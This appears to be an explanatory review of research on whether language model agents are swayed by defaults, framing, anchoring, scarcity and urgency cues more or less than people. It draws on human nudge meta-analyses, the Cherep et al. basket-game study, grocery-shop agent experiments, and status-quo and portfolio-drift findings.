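# Do Language Model Agents Inherit Human Susceptibility to Defaults and Framing?

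## What are these biases, and how is susceptibility measured?

Psychologists and economists have found many cases in which how a choice is presented changes what people choose, even though the options stay the same. In recent years, researchers have run the same kinds of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have also begun to test agents, which are language models that use tools or web pages to act on a user's behalf. Agents can already browse shops, compare products and pay for them, mostly on websites designed for human customers.

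Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee machine. The product page shows a price of £149 next to a crossed-out "was £249". The box for a three-year protection plan is already ticked. Beside it is a warning that buyers without the plan "could lose the full £149" if the machine fails. The page also has a banner reading "only 3 left" and a ten-minute countdown.

The ticked box is a default, the option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another. Defaults work partly because of status quo bias, a preference for the existing option, or for doing nothing, that is stronger than its merits justify. The "was" price may cause anchoring, in which a number seen earlier influences a later numerical judgment, here of what the machine is worth. The warning may produce a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words, usually as gains or as losses.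 The seller could instead have written that the plan "keeps your £149 safe". The banner is a scarcity cue (few units remain) and the clock is an urgency cue (little time remains).

All five are part of the page's choice architecture, which is how it presents the options rather than what they are. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts choices without removing options or materially changing their costs. Some of these cues may also carry real information. If the shop really did charge £249 last week, or really has only three machines left, a sensible buyer could take that into account, so a shift in choice does not by itself prove a mistake.

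### How large are the effects in people?

A well-known online experiment on defaults asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when the default was "not a donor", compared with 82% when it was "donor" and 79% when there was no default. Switching from the default took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap.

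In the standard framing experiment, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants saw the same programmes described by deaths (400 die for certain, or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die), and only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman had demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. They asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, and the median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

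In the classic study of scarcity, published in 1975, Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole found that participants rated a cookie as more desirable when it came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten. Research on urgency is more recent. In 2018, Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee showed that people more often picked a lower-paying task when it was about to expire, even though they had ample time to do either one.

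Researchers usually compare such results using Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Columbia Business School's *defaults are not same default* summarises a meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson, which pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68. For a choice between two equally liked options, 0.68 corresponds to a gap of roughly 27 percentage points between the two conditions. Effects were larger in consumer settings, which matters for shopping agents, and two of the 58 studies found that the default backfired. The 2023 meta-analysis *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 estimates, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

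The first Many Labs project (2014) is probably the best benchmark for framing and anchoring. It repeated both experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. The disease problem, which tests framing, had an effect size of about 0.6, roughly half the original. All four anchoring questions had effect sizes above 1. For scarcity and time-limited offers, a 2022 meta-analysis by Belinda Barton, Natalina Zlatevska and Harmen Oppewal found a positive average effect that varied with the type of cue and product. It measured intention to buy, which is weaker evidence than an actual purchase.

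### Which human figure?

Researchers disagree about how large the average effect of a nudge is, which affects any claim that models are "as biased as people". Mertens (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 450 effect sizes from over 200 studies and found an average of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. But published averages tend to be too high, because researchers are more likely to write up positive results than null ones, and journals are more likely to accept them.

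Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The overall estimate fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. For nudges that supply information, the corrected estimate was zero, with strong evidence against any average effect. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults, it was 0.12, with an interval reaching 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided.

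For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas inside US government, so no failed trials were left out. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, because a small trial needs a large, and often lucky, result to reach statistical significance. In an earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report a median of 484 people per treatment group in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials.

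The nudges behind that working paper's 1.4-point figure were mostly reminders, simplified letters and comparisons with other people, and the main analysis left out the one trial that changed a default. The figure is therefore a poor benchmark for a model's response to a pre-ticked box.

Other critics doubt that the average means anything, corrected or not. On the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, discussed the largest food effect in the Mertens data, a d of 3.08. It came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the portions were bigger. Averaging that with the effect of a rearranged menu gives a number that describes neither. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also called for less focus on the average and more on when particular nudges work.

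Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction itself. The correcting models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. When that curve is centred near zero, the models can account for 91% of observed effects being positive only by supposing that many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few big ones, would also fit the data, and the data alone are not enough to tell which distribution is right. The blog's own estimate of 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60) covers only the positive results, so it leaves out nudges that failed or backfired.

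The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. *Rejoinder*, a reply from the Maier side on Bayesian Spectacles, puts the standard deviation of true effects at 0.32 after correction. If those effects were normally distributed around a mean of 0.04, about three in ten nudges would still have a true effect above 0.2.

Average effects in wider syntheses also shrink after correction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of fourteen nudge meta-analyses in which the average effect drops from 0.27 to 0.004 after adjustment for small studies, though this adjustment can overcorrect. In an abstract carried by New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025), Tim Kaiser and colleagues report that correction reduces the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063 across behaviour-change programmes in general, including those using incentives.

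If a model shifted by 0.4 standard deviations when a page preselects an option, it would look about as susceptible as people against the published nudge average of 0.43, ten times as susceptible against 0.04, and fairly resistant against the 0.68 for defaults. Only a human baseline in the strict sense, the behaviour of people given the same task, avoids this problem.

### From predicting text to clicking a button

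In its main phase of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its parameters are adjusted on an enormous body of writing so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues a passage the way similar passages tend to continue, and people with ordinary human habits wrote most of those passages. Some of the training text also describes the experiments above, along with the answers.

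Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. They usually also train the model on people's ratings of its answers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) identify human-made text, human-written instructions and human ratings as likely sources of human biases in models.

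A conversational model normally answers directly, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in intermediate text. Many current models let the user choose how much they reason, a setting known as reasoning effort. The model's final choice is conditioned partly on the intermediate text, so extra reasoning can give a cue more weight as well as less, depending on what the model writes about it.

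An agent runs a language model in a loop. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent perceives the page, plans over several steps, moves between elements and commits to a choice by acting. The agent receives the page as an image, as a structured list of the page's elements (the "document object model" that a browser builds), or as both. The model then issues a command such as a click, the page changes, and the loop starts again.

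This matters for experiments on cues because when a cue has no effect, the agent may have resisted it or may never have registered it. In the coffee machine example, the text version of the page may include the words "was £249" but lose the strikethrough, and the agent may see only a single reading of a countdown. The ticked box differs in another way, because the agent can keep it by doing nothing but must take an extra step to untick it.

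### Measuring a shift

Susceptibility is how much a cue changes choices or estimates compared with a matched condition without the cue. For choices:

Susceptibility = P(target | cue) − P(target | no cue)

The target is the option the cue favours, and P is the share of runs in which the model picks it. If the model picks the protection plan in 50% of runs when the box starts unticked and in 90% when it starts ticked, its susceptibility is 40 percentage points.

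Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. A rise from 50% to 90% is therefore a change of 40 percentage points and an odds ratio of 9. In the online grocery shop built by Halimeh's team, preselecting a product multiplied the odds of its purchase by 8.7, while its share of choices rose from about 50% to 92% with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning effort. The team later describes this as a roughly ninefold increase in the "likelihood" of choosing the product, which is true of the odds, but a probability that starts at 50% can at most double.

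The same odds ratio can stand for very different shifts, depending on where the choice started:

| Share choosing the target without the cue | Share with the cue, at an odds ratio of 9 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 points |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 points |

Odds ratios are useful near the ends of the scale. A move from 90% to 99% is only 9 points, but it cuts refusals from one in ten to one in a hundred. A reader who has both the starting and final percentages can judge the change in points or in odds.

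The choice of comparison condition matters as much as the choice of statistic. In the organ donation experiment, donation rates under the two defaults differed by 40 points. Compared with the neutral question, the "donor" default raised donation by only 3 points, while the "not a donor" default raised refusal by 37. The average shift towards the default was therefore 20 points, half the difference between the two defaults. Framing experiments seldom have a neutral version, because any description has to use some words. Their results usually measure the difference between two wordings, such as the 50 points in the disease problem, so they are not directly comparable with a shift from a neutral question.

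A model may also have preferences unrelated to the cue, such as favouring the option on the left or preferring organic coffee to ordinary coffee. Suppose it picks the organic coffee 80% of the time on a neutral page and 90% of the time when the page preselects it. An experimenter who assumed a 50% starting point would report a shift of 40 points, when the true shift is 10. A control condition corrects this error, but a product already chosen 80% of the time still has little room to rise. Preselecting the ordinary coffee instead might raise its share from 20% to 60%.

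Halimeh and colleagues address both problems in their design. They randomised the order of the categories and the position of the two products in each category. They also counterbalanced the targets, so that half of the agents saw a cue favouring one set of products and half saw a cue favouring the other. With this design, a model that picks product A with probability q on a neutral page has an expected baseline of ½q + ½(1 − q), which equals 50% for any q. In the coffee example, the counterbalanced result would be a rise from 50% to 75%. That rise is a fair measure of the cue's overall effect, although it averages a shift of 10 points with one of 40.

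Text-only experiments apply the same logic to pairs of prompts. In one example from Malberg and colleagues, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must choose what percentage of a budget to spend promoting a new service. The treatment prompt adds only one question, whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers each prompt in a separate call, without access to its other answer. The study's score runs from −1 to 1. When both answers are measured from zero, it is the difference between them divided by the larger one. A rise from 10% to 20% scores three times as high as a rise from 50% to 60%, so the scores do not translate directly into percentage points.

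For open-ended estimates, a common alternative is the anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. A value of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Sample sizes mean different things for models and people. A human experiment with 600 participants samples 600 people with their own tastes and histories. The 3,600 "agents" in the grocery experiment were repeated runs of six models, with 100 runs for each combination of model, reasoning setting and condition. Runs of the same model differ largely because it picks its words partly at random, and we learn only about that model by adding more of them.

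### Three questions inside "inherit"

The claim that models inherit human biases can mean that their choices shift in the same direction as people's, by the same amount, or for the same reasons. Each meaning requires different evidence.

The direction of the effect is the easiest to establish. It requires a sound control condition and a shift with the same sign as the human one. Comparing the size of the effect requires data from people who did the same task with the same products, wording and measure, as the nudge dispute shows. Even if the averages match, they can hide different behaviour. Among people, a 40-point shift may come from a minority who always follow the cue and a majority who never do. In a model, it may be a 40-point change in the probability that a single system, used by every customer, chooses a given option.

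Cause is the hardest to establish, because several explanations can fit a matching shift. People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because changing it takes effort, or because giving it up feels like a loss. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing what each depends on. If a model keeps the protection plan because it treats the tick as advice, a note that the shop ticks boxes at random should weaken the effect. If extra steps deter it, putting the untick button two pages away should strengthen the effect. Running both versions on people and on models would show whether the same changes affect both.

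## Do agents accept defaults and suggestions more readily than people do?

Many models accept defaults and suggestions more readily than people do, although the strongest reasoning models come close to people. In the most direct comparison, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), fourteen language models played a game that people had already played, with the same kinds of prizes, costs and cues. The game and the human data come from *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023), which studied how nudges change what people look at before they choose.

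### The basket game

Each round shows a table with one column per basket and one row per type of prize. The cells contain the number of prizes of each type in each basket. They start hidden, and the player pays to reveal them one at a time, usually at 2 points each. The value of each type of prize is visible from the start. When the player picks a basket, the round pays:

Payoff = Σ (value of a prize × number of those prizes in the basket) − cost of reveals

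The prize values in a round add up to 30 points, and baskets hold five prizes of each type on average, so a basket picked at random is worth about 150 points. Cherep and colleagues put the best achievable average at about 184 points after deductions for reveals.

In the default rounds, the player can accept or decline one particular basket before revealing anything. This basket has the most prizes in total, and the instructions truthfully state that it would pay the most if all prizes were worth the same. A player who declines it can still choose it later.

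Suppose a round has two types of prize and three baskets, with these invented numbers:

| Basket | A prizes | B prizes | Payoff if A = 15 and B = 15 | Payoff if A = 27 and B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 135 | 123 |
| 2 (the default) | 3 | 9 | 180 | 108 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 150 | 198 |

When both prizes are worth 15 points, basket 2 is the best choice. A player who accepts it immediately earns 180, while one who declines and reveals all six cells ends up with the same basket and earns 168. When A is worth 27 and B is worth 3, basket 2 is the worst choice. A player who accepts it earns 108, while one who declines and reveals the three A cells, for 6 points, finds basket 3 and earns 192.

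The displayed prize values let the player tell these two situations apart before accepting. If the values are similar, the recommendation gives the answer without using any points, but if one prize is worth much more than the others, its row is worth revealing. In that case, one more A prize is worth 27 points, so a 2-point reveal is worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of leading to a basket with one more A prize. For B prizes, which are worth 3 points each, the chance would have to be above 67%.

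Always accepting the default is still a decent policy on average. If the values were reversed, with A worth 3 and B worth 27, basket 2 would be worth 252 instead of 108. The average of the two is 180, the same as with equal values. A basket with more prizes overall also tends to have more of the valuable kind, so the default usually beats a random pick even when the values are very unequal.

The models played a text version. They received the table with question marks in the hidden cells and called functions to reveal a cell, select a basket, or accept or decline the default. Seven models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3, o3 Mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and four from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro). Each model played about 300 to 340 rounds for every combination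 of nudge type and prompt style. One prompt contained only the instructions, another added an instruction to reason step by step, and a third added twelve example rounds played by people.

### Nearly everyone takes the default

When the game presented one basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when the game made no recommendation. Without a recommendation, most models also chose that basket close to 51% of the time. With the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it in 100% of rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini in 99%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 94%. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two Gemini 2.5 models did not differ significantly from people.

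People accepted the default in 88% of rounds, so no model could exceed their rate by more than 12 points. A model that went from 51% to 100% shifted by 49 points, compared with 37 for people. The difference looks larger in terms of refusals, since people turned the default down in about one round in eight and four of the models never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest reported shift, 65 points, because it started at only 34%. The significance tests compare rates with the default present, which were 99% for this model and 88% for people, so they understate how much more the model moved.

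### Suggestions and cheaper rows

The default carries useful information, so accepting it often could be reasonable. The suggestion rounds better test whether a model follows a cue regardless of its value, because the game picks the suggested basket at random. The game also reveals one of that basket's high-value cells for free, which makes the suggestion look better than it usually is.

In one version, the suggestion came at the start of the round, and people took it 35% of the time. Eight of the fourteen models took it significantly more often: every OpenAI model except o3 and GPT-5, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two Claude 3 models. In the other version, the game offered an extra basket after the player made a provisional choice. People switched to it 25% of the time. Many models switched 42% to 77% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time and o3 Mini only 7%. In both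 versions, the rates for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 did not differ significantly from people's.

Cherep and colleagues describe the two low rates as "inversely hypersensitive" because timing does not change what a suggestion is worth. But differing from people is not necessarily a mistake here. If there are already five baskets, a random sixth will be the best of them one time in six, so a fully informed player would switch about 17% of the time, ignoring the free cell. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 13% is closer to that figure than people's 25%, while the rates of 42% to 77% are much harder to defend.

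In the highlighting rounds, the game deducted 1 point for each cell revealed in one randomly chosen row, the highlighted row, and 3 points for each cell revealed in the others. When the highlighted row had the most valuable prize, people made their first reveal there 94% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for Claude 3 Haiku, so these two models missed a useful cue. When the highlighted row did not have the most valuable prize, people's rate fell to 57%, but most models hardly adjusted. Gemini 1.5 Pro still started there 100% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 98%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97%, GPT-5 Mini 95%, o3 Mini 93%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86% and GPT-4o 83%.

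This is weaker evidence of a bias than the suggestion results, because a lower price is an incentive as well as a cue. Cherep and colleagues count a first look at the cheap row as suboptimal whenever another prize is worth more. Suppose one point buys information about a 10-point prize in the cheap row, and three points buy information about an 18-point prize in the other row. Starting with the cheap row is then sensible, because it offers 10 points of prize value per point spent, compared with 6 for the other row. If the cheap row's prize were worth only 2 points, starting there would be a poor choice. The 57% figure for people is therefore not an error rate, and a model at 90% is not necessarily making more mistakes than they are.

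### Does better information help?

The fourth type of nudge reveals six cells for free at the start of the round instead of pointing the player to a basket. Three of the cells are always random. The other three are also random in one condition, have the most extreme values in another, and in the "optimal" condition are chosen by a model of how people search.

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, set out an early version of that model. It is "resource-rational", meaning that it assumes people make the best use of limited time and attention. The decision maker starts with a belief b about the hidden values. Each further step of thinking or looking changes b and has a cost. Stopping earns the expected payoff of the best option given what the decision maker now believes:

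Reward for one more look = −(cost of looking)

Reward for stopping = expected payoff of the best option, given b

A nudge changes this problem, for example by making some looks cheaper or free. The researchers simulated a decision maker who chooses each look as if it were the last before deciding, then searched for the nudge that gave this simulated person the highest payoff after costs. In the 2020 experiment, the nudges made certain cells cheaper to reveal, and participants made better decisions with less effort. The 2023 paper extended the approach to defaults, suggestions and highlighting.

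In the basket game, the optimal cells helped people and most of the models:

| Average payoff | Random cells | Extreme cells | Optimal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |
| o3 | 170 | 174 | 178 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 |

GPT-4o Mini stayed at 130 to 138 points whichever cells the game revealed, so better information apparently made little difference. Cherep and colleagues also tried to build nudges specifically for language models from records of how the models had played. For the stronger reasoning models, these nudges were no better than the one designed for people.

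These results suggest that sensitivity to choice architecture is a defect only when a player responds to a cue regardless of its value. A player that earns more when the revealed cells are more informative is also responding to how the choice is presented, as it should.

### Good payoffs can hide indiscriminate acceptance

GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points in the rounds without a default, less than the 150 it would have earned by picking baskets at random. It lost points because it spent heavily on reveals, often uncovering whole rows or columns. When offered a default, it accepted every time, and in those rounds nearly all the models, like people, averaged 175 to 179 points. Payoffs from the default rounds alone would therefore make this model look equal to people, even though its results in the other rounds show that it had not learned to choose well.

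The comparison also counts against the most alarming reading of the default result, because the models that accepted every default did no worse on average than people, who sometimes declined and earned 175 points. Accepting every default takes little effort and works in this game because the default is usually good. It would fail if someone changed how the default was selected, and a high score in the original game would not reveal that weakness.

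Nine models earned about as much as people or more when there was no suggestion. When the game added suggestions, which were a less helpful cue, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 still did. People's payoffs barely changed, at 171 points without a suggestion and 171 to 174 with one. GPT-4o also earned 171 without a suggestion, but fell behind people when the game added one.

People and models also differed in how they searched, which payoffs alone did not show. Cherep and colleagues compared the number of cells revealed by people and by each model, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was significant for nearly every model, with values from 0.27 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 Turbo often chose a basket after revealing almost nothing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured particular parts of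 the table, such as the leftmost columns. Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on these habits. The examples of human play made some models search less erratically but did not remove their excess sensitivity to nudges.

### More reasoning, at a price

In the main experiment, every reasoning model ran at its provider's default setting. A further experiment varied the reasoning effort of three models. GPT-5 ran at minimal, low and medium effort, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran at low and medium. The labels mean different things for different models. The "low" limit was 128 reasoning tokens for Gemini and 1,024 for Claude, the same as Gemini's "medium" limit.

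With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time, much like the older models. The rate fell as reasoning effort rose, and at medium effort all three models chose the default less often than people did (88%). Cherep and colleagues call this "inverse sensitivity", but a default makes a model less likely to choose an option only if the model chooses it less often than it would without a default. For most models, that baseline was close to 51%.

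The results for suggestions were less consistent. GPT-5 took the early suggestion 64% of the time at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, compared with 35% for people. But it switched to the late suggestion only 13% of the time at either setting. The gap between early and late suggestions narrowed to roughly the human level as effort increased. Claude at both settings and Gemini at medium effort did not take the early suggestion more often than people did.

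Highlighting was the exception. All the models looked first at the cheap row more often than people did when its prize was not the most valuable, though the difference was significant only for GPT-5 at minimal effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro at medium effort. More reasoning steadily reduced this tendency in GPT-5, but in Gemini it was stronger at medium effort than at low. If the cheap row is often a reasonable place to start, as the 10-point example suggests, more reasoning might justify that choice rather than prevent it.

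The extra reasoning was expensive. Even at low effort, GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step, and a default round takes one to twelve steps, so a single choice could use 200 to 6,000 tokens. Cherep and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much in the default rounds at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. For an agent making thousands of decisions a day, they estimate the extra cost at hundreds or thousands of dollars a month. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when the default was present as when it was absent, possibly because it used tokens to evaluate the offer.

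*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), an article about the study, reports that robust agents could cost 30 to 100 times more than "standard models". These figures compare only different settings of one model, GPT-5, in one type of round. The ratios are large partly because GPT-5 does so little reasoning at the minimal setting. They also depend on prices at the time of the study, so the finding that resisting a default took more computation is likely to remain true even if the ratios change.

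### How much of the excess comes from older models?

Cherep and colleagues conclude that most language model agents are "substantially more sensitive to nudges than humans". This table shows which models support that conclusion at their providers' default settings. For each cue, it omits models that the paper's text does not place in either group.

| Cue | People | Models that followed it more than people | Models not significantly different from people |
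|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, o3 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Early suggestion | 35% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 |
| Cheap row without the top prize | 57% | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 |

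The team's 2025 preprint covered eight models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini, the two Gemini 1.5 models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and concluded that all of them were hypersensitive in some way. In the table, each of the eight exceeds people on at least two of the three cues. The published paper added six newer models. Of these, only GPT-5 Mini exceeds people on at least two cues, while o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet exceed them on none. With the newer models included, the paper claims hypersensitivity for most models rather than all, with an exception for some reasoning models when they use enough reasoning effort.

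Older models account for most of the excess, but age doesn't explain all of it. GPT-5 Mini belongs to the same generation as GPT-5 and still took 99% of defaults. Reasoning before answering isn't enough either, since o3 Mini does that and accepted every default. The models that came closest to people were recent, large and able to reason at length, and the main comparison cannot separate the effects of those three traits. The effort experiment isolates the effect of reasoning by changing how much GPT-5 reasons while keeping the model the same. Although GPT-5 is one of the newest models in the study, it followed defaults about as often as one of the oldest when it did almost no reasoning.

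A nonsignificant difference also means only that the data could not rule out equal rates, not that the rates are equal. The smallest excess reported as significant for defaults was six points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a model could plausibly accept defaults a few points more often than people without the test detecting it. People accepted the default 88% of the time, so even a rise to 94% would halve the number of refusals. To show that a model matches people, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, say five points, and then find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

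Matching people may not be the right goal for agents. In the rounds without a default, GPT-5 averaged 167 points and people averaged 161, a significant difference. The rates at which people accepted defaults in the same game help test whether models have inherited human tendencies, but they don't show how often a good agent should accept a default.

### From a text game to a real shop

Every choice in the game has a known value, so the researchers could tell whether following a cue helped or hurt, which is rarely possible with real products. But the game's "default" differs from a ticked box on a web page in ways that could change the result.

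The basket game is weak evidence about inertia because the player has to accept or decline the default, whereas a shopper keeps a ticked protection plan by doing nothing. The instructions also describe the default as a recommendation and explain what it is good for. Accepting a truthful recommendation is reasonable when you know nothing else about the baskets, and people may also read ordinary defaults as advice. A model that accepts every recommended basket might still untick a box that adds £30 to the bill, particularly if the user has asked it to keep costs down. In the game, the models were only collecting points and had no user with such preferences.

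Other differences could make real agents more vulnerable. In the game, a rule that isn't designed to mislead selects the default, which is usually a good basket. A shop can preselect whatever earns it the most money, and change the page if it notices that agents accept everything. In Dolan's article, Manuel Cherep distinguishes nudges from deliberate attacks on agents, because developers may be able to detect and remove attacks, but every page has to present its options in some way. He also says the effects might look different in real-world settings.

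Some evidence suggests that the sensitivity extends beyond the game. Cherep and colleagues found it again in a supplementary experiment using real data, and *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that nudges also influenced agents' choices in a realistic online shop. The grocery experiment by Halimeh's team used an actual preselected product, and agents still bought it far more often. But these results don't show that the 99% and 100% acceptance rates would hold on a checkout page, where the default may be a bad deal and the agent can see the price.

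## Do models favour the status quo when no option is preselected?

Models often favour doing nothing, in some tests more strongly than people do. There is less evidence that they favour an option simply because it is already in place. Researchers use "status quo bias" for both tendencies, and sometimes for accepting a preselected option.

Suppose an agent handles a company's coffee orders and has to choose between two suppliers, one of which the company already uses. A different pair of tests would reveal each tendency:

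| What the agent may favour | Pair of tests |
|---|---|
| A preselected option | Tick the box for one supplier, then for the other |
| The option already in place | Describe one supplier as the current one, then the other, with no box ticked |
| Inaction | Let the contract renew unless the agent cancels it, then let it lapse unless the agent renews it |

An automatic renewal is also a default. But an agent that prefers inaction will accept whatever follows from not acting, including the loss of its current supplier. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias when it leads people to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, credits Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron with distinguishing it experimentally from status quo bias in 1992.

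### Making the same option the current one

The standard test for people comes from *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988). Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and had to choose between four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance was cash. In the others, much of it was already in one of the four investments, and students read that the taxes and fees for changing it were insignificant.

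Municipal bonds attracted 47% of students when the bonds were the existing investment, 32% in the neutral version and 21% when the money was in something else. Only 19 students saw the version with bonds already in place, so these percentages are rough. But the same ordering appeared for 46 of the 66 options tested across the questionnaire. Pooling the answers gave two equations:

Share choosing an option when it is the current one = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

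Share choosing it when another option is the current one = 0.83 × neutral share

If half of people would choose an option in the neutral version, about 58% therefore choose it when it is the current option and 42% when it is an alternative. Being the current option helps unpopular options most, raising a neutral share of 10% to about 25% but one of 80% only to about 83%.

The design has two weaknesses. The current option always came first in the list, so part of its advantage may be an order effect. Keeping the inherited portfolio also required no action, so the result could reflect a preference for inaction as well as for the existing investment.

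Malberg and colleagues used a simpler design in their 2024 test of 20 models. They offered two options, swapped which one was the status quo, and asked for an answer on a seven-point scale. Like most framing experiments, theirs had no neutral version, so the comparable figure in the student data is the full 17-point gap between the two equations.

### Portfolios left to drift

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model, GPT-5.2, in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts seeking financial advice, then simulated the lives of people who followed the model's answers every year. Market returns keep changing the share of a portfolio held in equities (company shares). If a rising market pushes that share from 60% to 66%, an investor can sell some equities to return to 60% or leave the portfolio alone.

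The researchers compared the actual change in the equity share with the change that market returns alone would have caused. The slope relating the two is 0 if investors fully undo the market-driven drift and 1 if they leave it in place. With GPT-5.2's advice, the slope was close to 1, compared with about 0.5 in an earlier study of real households and roughly 0 in a standard economic model. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash also let portfolios drift substantially.

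Because the simulated returns are random, the existing portfolio varies for reasons unrelated to the investor's preferences, much as it did for Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students. The drift persisted when the prompt listed the current holdings, so missing information doesn't explain it. A more structured prompt that mentioned lifetime financial planning also made little difference.

Still, this may not be a preference for the existing portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model tended to advise people on where to put new savings and seldom told them to rebalance what they already had, but it may just have been answering the question users asked. A direct test would ask whether to keep 66% in equities or return to 60%, and then reverse the two figures. The comparison with people is also loose, because the household figure comes from their real portfolios rather than from the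 same task.

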